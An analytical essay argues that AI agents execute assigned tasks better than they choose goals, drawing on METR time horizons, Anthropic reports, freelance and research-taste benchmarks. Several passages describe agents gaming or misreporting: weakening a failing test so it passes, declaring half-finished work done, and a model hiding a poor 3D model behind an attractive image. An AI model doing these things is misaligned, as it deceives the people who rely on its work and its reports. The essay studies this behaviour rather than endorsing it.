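# The gap between what AI agents can execute and what they are ready to decide

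## The claim: doing a task and deciding what the task should be

An AI agent is an AI model that works through many steps with tools, such as files, a programming environment or a web browser, and gets the results of its actions as it goes. A chatbot answers a question about a software bug with text, whereas an agent opens the code, runs it, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again. The word "agent" suggests more independence than most of these systems have, since a person normally tells them what to do. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and benchmarks, points out that the independent pursuit of goals has historically not been a requirement for calling something an agent, and that most AI agents are not fully autonomous.

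AI agents have quickly become better at carrying out assigned tasks, and can now complete software tasks that take a skilled person many hours. The claim is that this ability arrived well before the ability to decide reliably which tasks are worth doing, when a task is finished, and when to drop it. If this is true, a company can hand most of its work to agents and still need people for the small part that involves making these decisions.

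### The claim as Anthropic states it

The clearest published version of this claim is in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 article by Marina Favaro and Jack Clark. The article describes how far Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has handed AI development over to AI. Favaro and Clark write that Claude can work out how to solve a loosely described engineering problem, so people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. Claude can also match or outperform skilled humans at running a well-specified experiment. But they write that "large performance gaps persist" when Claude has to exercise judgment in choosing goals, in both engineering and research.

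They illustrate this with an employee's career. A newcomer gets a task that someone else has specified, such as fixing a broken export button. A more experienced engineer gets a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and designs the approach. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

In the article's example of work like the network task, a routine upgrade had begun to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer asked Claude to investigate, giving it little more than some text and access to the computing cluster. Claude tested one environment setting at a time, isolated an obscure debugging flag, reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. On the most open-ended tasks in Anthropic's internal use, Claude's success rate reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged success, so the figure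 deserves some caution, though the increase is hard to doubt.

Favaro and Clark give no such figure for the gap in choosing goals, such as planning the next quarter's work. They describe what people at Anthropic still do better: choosing which problems matter, deciding which results to trust, and recognising when an approach has reached a dead end. These judgments are needed for much more than quarterly planning. A researcher may have to decide that an approach has failed several times a week, in the middle of a project whose overall aim nobody disputes, and according to Anthropic, Claude is weak at this too.

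### Five terms

*Execution* is carrying out a task whose goal and test of success someone else has set. For example, Anthropic gives every Claude model it releases some code that trains a small AI model. Claude has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks.

*Method choice* is deciding how to reach a goal that is already set. In April 2026 Anthropic published a project in which agents worked on an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was how much of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, and they proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, though the result did not transfer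 cleanly to production-scale models. The agents made all the method choices, but people set the goal by choosing the problem and writing the scoring rubric.

*Goal choice* is deciding which task is worth doing, what counts as done, and when to abandon it.

*Decision authority* is permission to act on one's own choice without prior approval. It depends on how a model is deployed and is not a direct measure of the model's ability, so a developer can quickly give the same model more or less of it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) defines autonomy this way, by the role the user keeps. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who drives the decisions and long-term planning, and the agent helps on demand. At higher levels, the agent leads the work and asks the user, now a consultant, for expertise and preferences. Higher still, the user is an approver whom the agent involves only in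 specified risky situations.

An agent has *decision readiness* when it has demonstrated that it chooses goals reliably enough for a given degree of decision authority. An agent that chooses goals well is not ready in this sense until there is good evidence that it does. More authority requires stronger evidence, so an agent would need a better record to plan the quarter than to drop a failed experiment.

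| Work | What the agent receives | What it has to supply |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the export button | The goal, an obvious test of success, most of the method | Execution |
| Find out why the network slows under load | The goal and a rough idea of what an answer looks like | Method choice and execution |
| Decide what to build next quarter | The organisation's broad purpose | Goal choice, before anything else can start |

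### Older versions of the distinction

Engineers separated deciding from doing long before language models. Research on automation started from a single scale, which shows only how automated a system is overall. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces today's autonomy levels for agents back to one such scale, the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank proposed for undersea teleoperation. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) gave each of four functions its own level, from fully manual to fully automatic: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. A machine can therefore carry out actions with no human help while a person makes every decision. To choose how much to automate, they looked mainly at the effects on human performance, and then at criteria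 such as how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a decision would be.

The present claim takes its form from this model, but only part of its content. "Decision and action selection" can mean picking a response to a situation in a system whose purpose its designers settled years earlier, which is closer to choosing a method than choosing a goal. The same is true of some current engineering work. *Integrating Large Language Model Agents with Digital Twins for Industrial Autonomous Systems* (2026) separately rates how far a system automates turning a task into an ordered plan and how far it automates carrying out that plan, but the user still supplies the task.

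For *Automation of AI R&D*, a report for the research institute Epoch AI, Owen (2024) asked eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work and what AI might take over within five years. All eight expected automation in that period to centre on implementation, such as coding and debugging, rather than on creating hypotheses or analysing results. They disagreed widely about pace. Two expected agents to implement code and experiments from plain-language descriptions, and two expected only a modest effect on research. Six stressed that planning and hypothesis creation are extremely important to a project, although their descriptions suggested that this work takes little time compared with the engineering. One called finding the topic "such high leverage" because a poor topic undermines the rest of the project.

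The eight researchers Owen interviewed are a small sample, and they were forecasting. Owen separated high-level planning (research directions, conceptual ideas), which the interviews suggested would be hard to automate, from detailed planning (experiment plans, priorities), where the researchers disagreed. In his shorter account, *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, one researcher gives an example of open-ended planning that would resist automation: a model scores 75% on some measure, it has to reach 80%, and the agent must figure out how. This is method choice, since the target is fixed. Less than two years later, Anthropic reported that its agents handle work of this kind. If Anthropic is right, agents can already do part of what researchers in 2024 thought would be hard to automate, and the 2026 claim is narrower than theirs because it concerns only the choice of target.

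### Three things called speed

Discussions of what agents can do tend to use "fast" for three different quantities.

One is the time an agent takes per task. In the incident with the crashing training jobs, Claude did work in about two hours that would normally take two to three days.

Another is the length of the task that an agent can complete at all. The evaluation organisation METR measures this as a *time horizon*, which is the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Anthropic cites twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6 and at least sixteen for Claude Mythos Preview. The sixteen hours are the time a skilled person would need, although Anthropic's wording, that Mythos Preview "could work for" that long, can be misread as the agent's own running time. The agent may take less time or more without changing its time horizon.

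The last is the number of tasks that run in parallel. The agents in the weak-supervisor project worked at the same time, shared their findings, and used 800 hours in total. A single agent running day and night would have needed about 33 days.

Reported totals often mix these quantities. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of errors, work that the engineer in charge estimated would have taken a person four years. That total reflects both the speed of each fix and the number of fixes. Anthropic's optimisation test measures something different, how much faster code runs after the agent rewrites it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged about 52x in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. The speedup measures the quality of the agent's work, and Anthropic warns that it depends heavily on how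 much room for improvement the starting code leaves.

The claim about deciding rests mostly on task length, because a longer task gives an agent more chances to misjudge the task's purpose. The other two quantities, speed and the number of agents, affect how often somebody has to choose a goal. An agent that finishes in two hours needs a new goal the same morning, and fifty agents working in parallel need fifty goals, or one goal that divides well among them.

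### Cases near the line

The definitions work easily for the export button. Harder cases show what they commit one to.

Suppose the ticket for the button asks the agent to restore a missing column of customers' phone numbers, and the agent finds a comment in the code explaining that the legal department asked for its removal. The specification is wrong, or at least somebody needs to look at it again. Noticing the conflict takes the same skill as debugging, but deciding what to do about it takes a different one. If the agent restores the column, it pursues a goal that the person would probably withdraw if they knew about the legal department's request. If it leaves the column out and closes the ticket without saying so, it replaces the person's goal with its own. Stopping to ask is usually the safe option, but the agent still has to judge that this conflict is worth interrupting someone for,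 when it has passed over thirty smaller oddities in the same file.

An agent with no decision authority still needs enough competence in goal choice to recognise when a question about the goal has come up. Writers on autonomy levels have run into the same problem. The scale in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) includes a level at which the agent may decide when to transfer control back to a human. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* says it is an open question how even an agent at the lowest level can reliably detect that a decision depends on the user's preferences, so that it can pause.

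Now suppose the agent is told to make a failing test pass, and it edits the test to check less. This satisfies the literal instruction, but the engineer wanted a working button, and the test was meant to check for one. By weakening the test, the agent changed what counts as done, which is goal choice, and nobody had authorized it to do that. The same edit could be correct if the test required a date format that the company no longer uses. In that case the agent is again working from a faulty specification, and the engineer needs it to report the problem.

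This case is also ambiguous evidence, because it may not show poor judgment. A model might recognize that weakening the test is unacceptable if asked, but do it anyway because its training rewarded passing tests. It would then be failing to respect the limits of its authority, which is different from being unable to tell a good goal from a bad one. Both faults count against decision readiness, because readiness depends on reliability, but they need different remedies, and we cannot distinguish them by counting weakened tests alone.

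Choosing a software library (ready-made code that other people maintain) raises a third difficulty. An agent building a settings page finds two libraries that pass every test and picks one. Two years later, forty other pages depend on that library, its only maintainer has lost interest, and replacing it would take the team a quarter. The choice looked like an ordinary one about method, a single line in a configuration file, but in effect it slightly changed the plan for every later quarter.

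The definitions need a rule to deal with this, and the most workable one seems to be that a choice is a method choice to the extent that the given goal determines which options are better. If the goal leaves something unsettled that somebody will care about later, deciding it is a goal choice, however technical it looks. By this rule, the agent made a method choice with respect to the settings page and a goal choice with respect to the team. The size of an action does not show which kind of choice it involves.

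### Does whoever executes also decide?

The library leads to a more general objection. A twelve-hour task contains thousands of decisions, such as which file to open, which explanation to test next, and which warning to ignore. An agent that gets through all of them and ends with a good result has obviously decided well, so it seems strange to say that it can execute but cannot decide, and stranger as the tasks get longer. One of Owen's interviewees made a related argument about research that nobody has done before, saying that writing the code yourself and seeing all the decisions it involves is part of doing it well.

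But these decisions all serve a goal that came from outside. In the optimisation test, Claude makes many choices about how to rewrite the code, and every version is timed. A bad choice shows up within minutes, and the agent can reverse it. The work requires real intelligence, but it can be checked against an external standard at every step. There is no such check for deciding whether faster training code is what the laboratory most needs this month. Plenty of human engineers are excellent at rewriting code and mediocre at setting priorities.

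This reply is good for tasks like that one, but it breaks down in several places.

The usual assumption that the expert makes the decisions and the agent runs the numbers fails when the goal leaves a choice open. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes an experiment in which professional analysts, working with an AI agent, advised a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory programme. One of their choices was whether to measure productivity as yield per hectare or as yield per unit of cost. Either is defensible, and the cooperative's question does not specify which to use. Yet the choice can determine whether the programme appears to work, and it comes up in the middle of running the numbers. In the trial, the analysts mostly went with the option that the agent favoured.

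It also fails where the work changes the goal. Owen's interviewees described research as a loop in which an unexpected result while implementing an experiment can reveal something important about the higher-level problem. The same can happen in engineering. An agent investigating the slow network may find that most of the load comes from a job that nobody needs any more. Why the network slows down is then no longer the question worth answering, and the agent is in the best position to see this because it is doing the work. A person who keeps the choice of goals but never looks at the execution will miss it.

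The reply also fails because goals sit inside larger goals. Even the plan for next quarter serves the company's purpose, so if an external goal turned every decision under it into method, deciding what to build would be method too, and nothing would count as choosing a goal. The distinction between choosing a goal and choosing a method is better treated as one of degree. "Fix the export button" settles nearly every choice beneath it, while "Make the company do well" settles almost none, so a person or model given the second instruction has to decide most of what counts as success as well as do the work.

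The line between executing and deciding is clearest for checkable tasks, which a test, a proof or a measurement can score without an expert's opinion. An agent can complete very long tasks of that kind without showing much about its judgment. If it completes equally long tasks where the instructions left a lot open, and experts approve of the result, it has already shown some ability to choose goals. Completing twelve-hour tasks can therefore be strong evidence about an agent's judgment or hardly any, depending on how much the agent had to decide for itself.

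### Two theses under one claim

People who say that agents should do the work while humans decide may mean that models are worse at choosing goals than at executing tasks, which is an empirical claim. Or they may mean that people should choose the goals even if models choose them well, which is a normative claim.

A success rate in picking research projects can't be compared directly with a twelve-hour time horizon, so the natural way to state the empirical thesis is to compare models with skilled people on both. The thesis is that models are further behind skilled people in choosing goals than in executing tasks, and that on some execution tasks they are well ahead. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) gives a small example of the kind of result this thesis predicts. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences between pairs of safety research proposals 60% of the time,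 compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers.

Another Anthropic result points the other way. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions at which the researcher had gone off on a detour, and asked models what they would have done next. A separate Claude model that could see how the session turned out preferred the best model's suggestion to the human's 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These moments were selected because the human had erred. On a further 127 moments where the human's move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20% of the time. Choosing the next step in an investigation whose aim is fixed is also mostly a choice of method, though it involves some choice of goal when the right step is to give up on an approach. The rise from 51% to 64% is therefore evidence that the gap is closing for decisions that fall between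 doing a task and deciding what the task should be, but weaker evidence that it is closing for choosing what to investigate.

The normative thesis has a temporary and a permanent form. Amanda Askell, who leads the team at Anthropic that shapes Claude's character, gives a version of the temporary form in W Magazine's *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?* She says models should be very responsive to human oversight "right now", while people are still developing trust in them and an understanding of them. This argument would apply even if models chose well, because nobody can yet tell whether they do. The permanent form holds that people should keep the choice whatever the evidence turns out to be, for instance because they have to live with the results.

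Someone can hold either thesis without the other. A laboratory might agree that its agents pick experiments somewhat worse than its best scientists, and still let the agents pick the cheap, reversible ones because better choices wouldn't be worth the scientists' time. A hospital board might learn that a model's spending priorities match those of the best administrators, and still refuse to let the model set the hospital's priorities. If models equalled experts at goal choice on a benchmark, that would refute the empirical thesis but not the permanent form of the normative one.

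Evidence is easy to misread when doing a task is not distinguished from deciding what the task should be, as a recent outside investigation shows. METR spent eleven weeks between August and October 2026 examining how far AI speeds up research at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, in a response that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), says METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. This fits the empirical thesis, but poor choice of goals is only one possible reason; a model might also fail to execute work of that size. Outsiders cannot easily check which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the investigators found most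 informative, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports from the same investigation that human researchers remain in control of the process, with AI working largely as their research assistant. This describes who has the authority to decide, and doesn't further support the view that models choose poorly. Researchers would also remain in control if the models chose goals very well but Anthropic had decided not to let them choose.

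## What is measured when a model completes a long task

Much of the belief that agents execute well rests on time horizons, such as the twelve hours for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimates this number by fitting a curve to the model's many successes and failures on tasks of different lengths, not by watching it complete a single twelve-hour job.

### How METR obtains a time horizon

METR times people with the right expertise on each task and uses that time as the task's length. This measure has some empirical support, since METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that the time experts need strongly predicts whether a model will succeed. The original collection combined three sets of tasks so that weak and strong models could be measured on one scale. According to Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, the scale runs from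 66 single-step software tasks that take a person between one and thirty seconds to RE-Bench, whose problems are hard enough that most experts can only "make progress" in eight hours.

The model then attempts the tasks repeatedly, which gives an average success rate for each one. METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to success against the logarithm of task length. One way to write the curve is

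P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. Reading the same curve at 80% gives a shorter time. With b = 1, for example, doubling a task's length halves the odds of success. A success rate of 80% means odds of four to one, so the task has to be a quarter as long, and a model with a 50% horizon of sixteen hours would have an 80% horizon of four.

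The choice of success rate matters a good deal to anyone who wants to rely on an agent. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, notes that models improve at a similar rate on the 80% curve, but that the time horizons are much shorter. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, objects that 50% is a low bar and that there are no data at 95% or 99%. He is right that a 50% horizon is weak evidence of reliability, but it still works as a measure of change because every model is held to the same threshold.

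The length of the tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. Anthropic puts it at about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, about an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and twelve hours for Opus 4.6 a year after that. It estimates that the doubling time has shortened from seven months to four.

The latest estimates are much less precise than the early ones. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours around the twelve-hour estimate for Opus 4.6. For Mythos Preview, METR gives only a lower bound of sixteen hours and places the model at the upper end of what it can measure without new tasks. Locating the middle of a curve requires tasks on which the model often fails, and METR has few tasks long enough for that. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026),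 published in November 2026, presents METR's newer evaluations of public models, and its full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Sixteen hours is therefore best read as a lower bound from the first half of 2026.

Another doubt is whether equal steps on the scale mean equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimates the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. In the new estimates, difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, and the relation is close to linear elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude's rise from four minutes to an hour and a half probably looks more impressive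 on the graph than it was, because it covered most of the range where difficulty hardly rises, while its later rise to twelve hours was entirely outside that range.

### The goal and the scoring come with the task

Every METR task has a goal and an automatic way to score the result. In a list of differences between its tasks and real ones, which Witkin quotes, METR acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to reduce open-endedness and "the need for sensible value judgments". The tasks also involve no other agents, rarely require the model to economise on a limited resource, and rarely penalise mistakes.

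Most of these omissions remove occasions for goal choice. An engineer has to decide which experiments to skip only when computing is limited. If a mistake would delete a customer's data, somebody has to decide whether the task is worth the risk. A test without these features can measure how well an agent reaches an answer, which includes a lot of method choice, but it leaves the agent few decisions about the purpose of the work.

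METR is not unusual in this. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on agents and long tasks, defines a task as a desired end state with a checkable criterion for completing it. On that definition, the test starts after somebody has chosen the goal. The agent still partly decides when to stop, and the survey lists declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures of agents on long tasks. But the test's designer has settled what "done" means, and the agent only has to recognize whether it has met that criterion.

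A long time horizon is therefore strong evidence that a model can choose methods and carry them out on software tasks like those METR collects, but weak evidence about messier tasks. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that OpenAI's internal data show much slower growth on real research tasks than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

### Making code run faster

Anthropic's training-code test is the clearest case of execution towards a goal that someone else has set. The scoring is objective because the code either passes the correctness checks or fails them, and its running time is measured. The average speedup on the test rose from about 3x to about 52x in under a year.

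Anthropic cautions against reading the 52x figure as a speedup of real training runs, and says the informative part is how models compare with each other and with a person on the same task. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x, so on code that leaves a lot of room for optimization, recent models get far beyond what a skilled person achieves in a working day. Anthropic gives no figure for what a person would reach in a week, so we can't conclude that the model is thirteen times better than the researcher.

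Results are quite different on code that has little room left for improvement. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, and since May 2024 volunteers have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR had six models try to improve on the March 2026 record, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%. The apparent gains of two older models, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, were random noise. METR estimated, with a lot of uncertainty, that people worked about 16 hours for each 1% of speedup.

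The two tests used different models, so they can't be compared directly. But their goals and type of scoring are nearly the same, which suggests that much of the difference comes from how much room for improvement remained. The contributors METR interviewed said that most of their time went into ideas that failed. Once the easy gains are gone, the work is largely choosing an idea, testing it and giving it up, and timing the runs doesn't help with choosing what to test.

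METR has since used a fixed goal deliberately, to measure how much a better model helps a person. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script (code that gives an existing model further training) run faster. They were randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result after roughly 4.4 hours, a speedup of 1.8x. Because everyone had the same task, the speedup reflects execution and method, not the choice of what to work on. A researcher who spends half the week deciding what to try should therefore expect a smaller benefit over the whole week.

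### Execution with the plan supplied

In all these tests the agent still has to work out how to reach the goal. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) removes that from the task too. It defines planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying those steps out. Planning in this sense is mostly choosing a method, and execution covers less than the execution a time horizon measures.

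In the task, the model receives a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On each turn it gets one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. Because the words supply the plan and the dictionary supplies all the knowledge the model needs, any error must come from carrying out the steps.

Sinha and colleagues also work out how accuracy on a single step relates to the length of task a model can finish. Suppose the model gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of getting through H steps is then p multiplied by itself H times, or p^H. To find how many steps the model completes at success rate s, set p^H = s and take logarithms:

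H × ln(p) = ln(s), so H = ln(s) / ln(p)

For p = 0.99 and s = 0.5 this is −0.693 / −0.01005, or about 69 steps. Raising p to 0.999 gives about 693.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 22 |
| 0.995 | 138 | 45 |
| 0.999 | 693 | 223 |

When errors are rare, ln(p) is close to minus the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the number of steps. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% looks almost unchanged on a test of single steps, but it can finish tasks twice as long. This is the "illusion" of the title. Fewer errors per step could therefore double an agent's time horizon several times while its sense of which tasks are worth doing stayed the same.

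The formula holds only if accuracy is constant and independent from step to step, and if the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues assume both conditions only for the derivation, and their own experiments contradict the first. Nearly all the models they tested got the first step right almost every time. If accuracy had stayed at even 99%, the models would have lasted about 69 turns. The best of them, the open model Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15.

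To find out why accuracy fell over long tasks, the researchers edited the record of the conversation given to the model. With every earlier answer corrected, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy. With errors planted in the record, accuracy fell further, and it kept falling as the share of errors rose. A model becomes more likely to make mistakes when the record contains its earlier ones, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. Larger models showed it too. Models that write out their reasoning before they answer did not, and they could also do far more steps in one go. GPT-5 completed over 2,100 and Claude Sonnet 4 completed 432, whereas DeepSeek-V3 without such reasoning failed at four.

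The second assumption errs in the opposite direction. An agent that runs a test, sees it fail and repairs the code has recovered from an error, and most long software tasks allow this. I would not use the formula to predict how long any real agent will last, because the two assumptions skew the result in opposite directions by unknown amounts. The formula is useful for showing how sensitive success on long tasks is to small changes in reliability.

 

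### Whether execution is the strong side

On websites, execution is the weak part, at least for small models, yet the claim that models execute better than they decide depends on good execution. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) splits a web agent's work into three layers. In a shopping task, the high-level plan might be to filter by price, sort the results and select the top item. Low-level execution is the clicking, typing and scrolling each step requires. Replanning is what the agent does when a page doesn't behave as expected.

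Aghzal and colleagues used 104 tasks on live websites, with human plans based on experts' annotations. The plans that GPT-5 nano wrote in ordinary language were wordy but mostly sensible. About 61% of the human steps had a direct counterpart in the model's plans, another 30% or so were broken into smaller steps, and only 4% were missing. To isolate execution, the researchers gave the agent the human plan and checked whether it could carry out the steps. They conclude that low-level execution is the "dominant bottleneck", and the other two models they tested, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, showed the same pattern.

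All three models are small and cheap, and they worked from a text version of each page, so the result may not hold for the strongest agents of late 2026. The study also compares execution only with the choice of method, because the user's instruction had already settled the goal. An agent that has trouble using a drop-down menu might be better, or even worse, at deciding what to buy.

Agents also fail to carry out their own plans. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write plans and then passed each plan to a standard agent loop, in which the model picks one action at a time. A rule-based checker tested whether each run included the planned steps in order, allowing extra actions in between. The share of runs that followed the plan ranged from 12% (Gemma-4-26B on software repairs) to 68% (DeepSeek-V4-Flash on one of two sets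 of web tasks). Agents followed longer plans much less often. On simulated household tasks, Gemma followed 92% of its shortest plans, about 50% of those with four or five steps, 5% of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

These departures from the plan seem to have lowered success rates, though leaving a plan is sometimes right, since one written before the agent has opened any files may be wrong. When Oota and colleagues replaced the standard loop with software that enforced the chosen type of plan, success rose from 48% to 92% on the household tasks and from 36% to 44% on the software repairs. Some of that gain may not come from keeping to the plan, because one of the enforced types tries several candidate plans and keeps the most promising result. The models were also poor at choosing among the types. On every combination of model and benchmark, always using the single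 best type beat letting the model choose. So these agents were weak both at execution and at choosing a method, and the software around the model made up for part of the weakness.

### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests agents on work that people have sold. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built it from 240 projects by professional freelancers, including 3D models, architectural plans, animations, audio and web applications. Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* puts the median project at 11.5 hours of human work and $200, and the mean time at 28.9 hours. Each project includes a client's brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. Human evaluators compare the agent's version with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

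*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced the benchmark in October 2025, when the best agent passed 2.5% of projects. That figure is still cited, but it is out of date. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that an earlier figure of 16.1% for Fable 5 was based on 218 of the 240 projects.

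Even after a sixfold rise in less than a year, more than four projects in five still fall below professional standard. The contrast with METR's results is sharpest for Opus 4.6. Its time horizon is about twelve hours, slightly longer than the median freelance project, so it should pass about half of the projects if time horizons carried over to this work, but it passed only 4.17%.

Time horizons don't apply to these freelance projects. A time horizon depends on success falling as the time a person would need rises, and the Center for AI Safety found that this doesn't happen here. The kind of work matters more than its length. Current agents can't transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but they can finish in minutes some coding and digital art that would take a person hours. Models therefore execute much software work well but, so far, not most of the work freelancers sell.

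Newer models still have difficulty with office work too. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available marks on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a later round in which none of six models met Epoch's standard for an employee. These tasks are useful partly because they test both execution and decision-making. Planning a research project involves some choice of goal, so a low mark for it need not mean poor execution.

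The freelance projects also mix execution and judgment. At launch, evaluators marked 45.6% of the failures as poor quality and 35.7% as incomplete, though a project could have more than one fault. An agent that hands in half a video may have been unable to make the rest, or it may have judged half to be enough. The Center for AI Safety saw signs of the second problem, as agents tended to be too optimistic about their own work and rarely examined it critically. Results improved when a second agent reviewed each piece as a demanding client would and the first agent then revised it.

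Automated reviewers can overestimate how often models succeed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until its assessments of older models' work matched those of human evaluators. On GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, the judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but reported pass rates two to three times as high as the human evaluators did. GPT-5.5 had used an attractive picture from an image generator to hide the poor quality of its 3D model of a bathroom, which a reviewer would have to open the 3D file to notice.

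## Tests of a model's judgment about what to do

It is easy to measure how much faster an agent has made some code run, but much harder to tell whether speeding it up was the best use of the week. Finding out may take months, and nobody learns what the rejected alternative would have produced. Researchers who test how well models choose goals therefore need a substitute for the correct answer, and most have used expert opinion.

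### Ranking research proposals

To build *TASTE*, the benchmark on which Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, Baig and colleagues started with 93 research proposals. Full-time researchers had written these for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month fellowship in AI safety. Claude Opus 4.6 read the proposals and inferred questions that might have motivated them. One was what research would help when a system scores well on tests of its defences but new kinds of attack still get through. Opus 4.6 then drafted 80 proposals for each of 45 questions. Automated filtering and some human review cut these to three per question, or 135 in all.

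Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged the proposals. Four of them read the three proposals for each question, scored each from 1 to 5, and recorded how confident they were. A 1 meant a typical idea from a language model, and a 5 meant one at the level of an experienced full-time researcher. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

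Before the discussions, when one researcher preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After discussion, agreement was 68% among preferences that researchers held with strong confidence. Averaging two partners' first scores gave only 57%, so the conversations seem to have contributed something beyond averaging. In 17% of the disputes, one person had misread the proposal, which a conversation fixes quickly. More often, the researchers expected different experimental results (23%) or gave different weight to importance, feasibility and novelty (21%), and people can disagree about those even when they understand the proposal.

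Baig and colleagues built the benchmark from pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both judgments. They used no proposal more than ten times, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do, they compared each label with the scores of other researchers who hadn't discussed those proposals with the labeler. These researchers agreed with the label 77% of the time.

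Each of 19 models then read the same scoring guide as the researchers and predicted which proposal in each pair the researcher had preferred. Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with 41%. The newest model in the set, Claude Opus 5 from July 2026, scored 51%. The results do not include later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Fable 5.1.

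### How much 92 pairs can show

If a model is right with probability p on each of n independent pairs, its score has a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n)

A model that guesses on all 92 pairs would average 50%, with a standard error of 5.2 percentage points. About 95% of guessing models would score between 40% and 60%, and Fable 5's score, roughly 55 pairs out of 92, is at the upper edge of that range. A single guessing model would do at least that well about 4% of the time. But Baig and colleagues tested 19 models, and if all 19 had guessed independently, the chance that at least one would do that well is about 50%.

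The other scores are also consistent with guessing. With Fable 5 included, the scores average 52%, and their standard deviation is about 5 points, which is the spread that guessing alone would produce. I would therefore read very little into the ranking of the models, which also changes with the instructions. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own preference instead of a prediction of the researcher's, Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62%, and the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 rose from 56% to 62%. A benchmark needs about 190 independent pairs, twice as many as this one has, to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a model with a true accuracy of 60% from one that is guessing.

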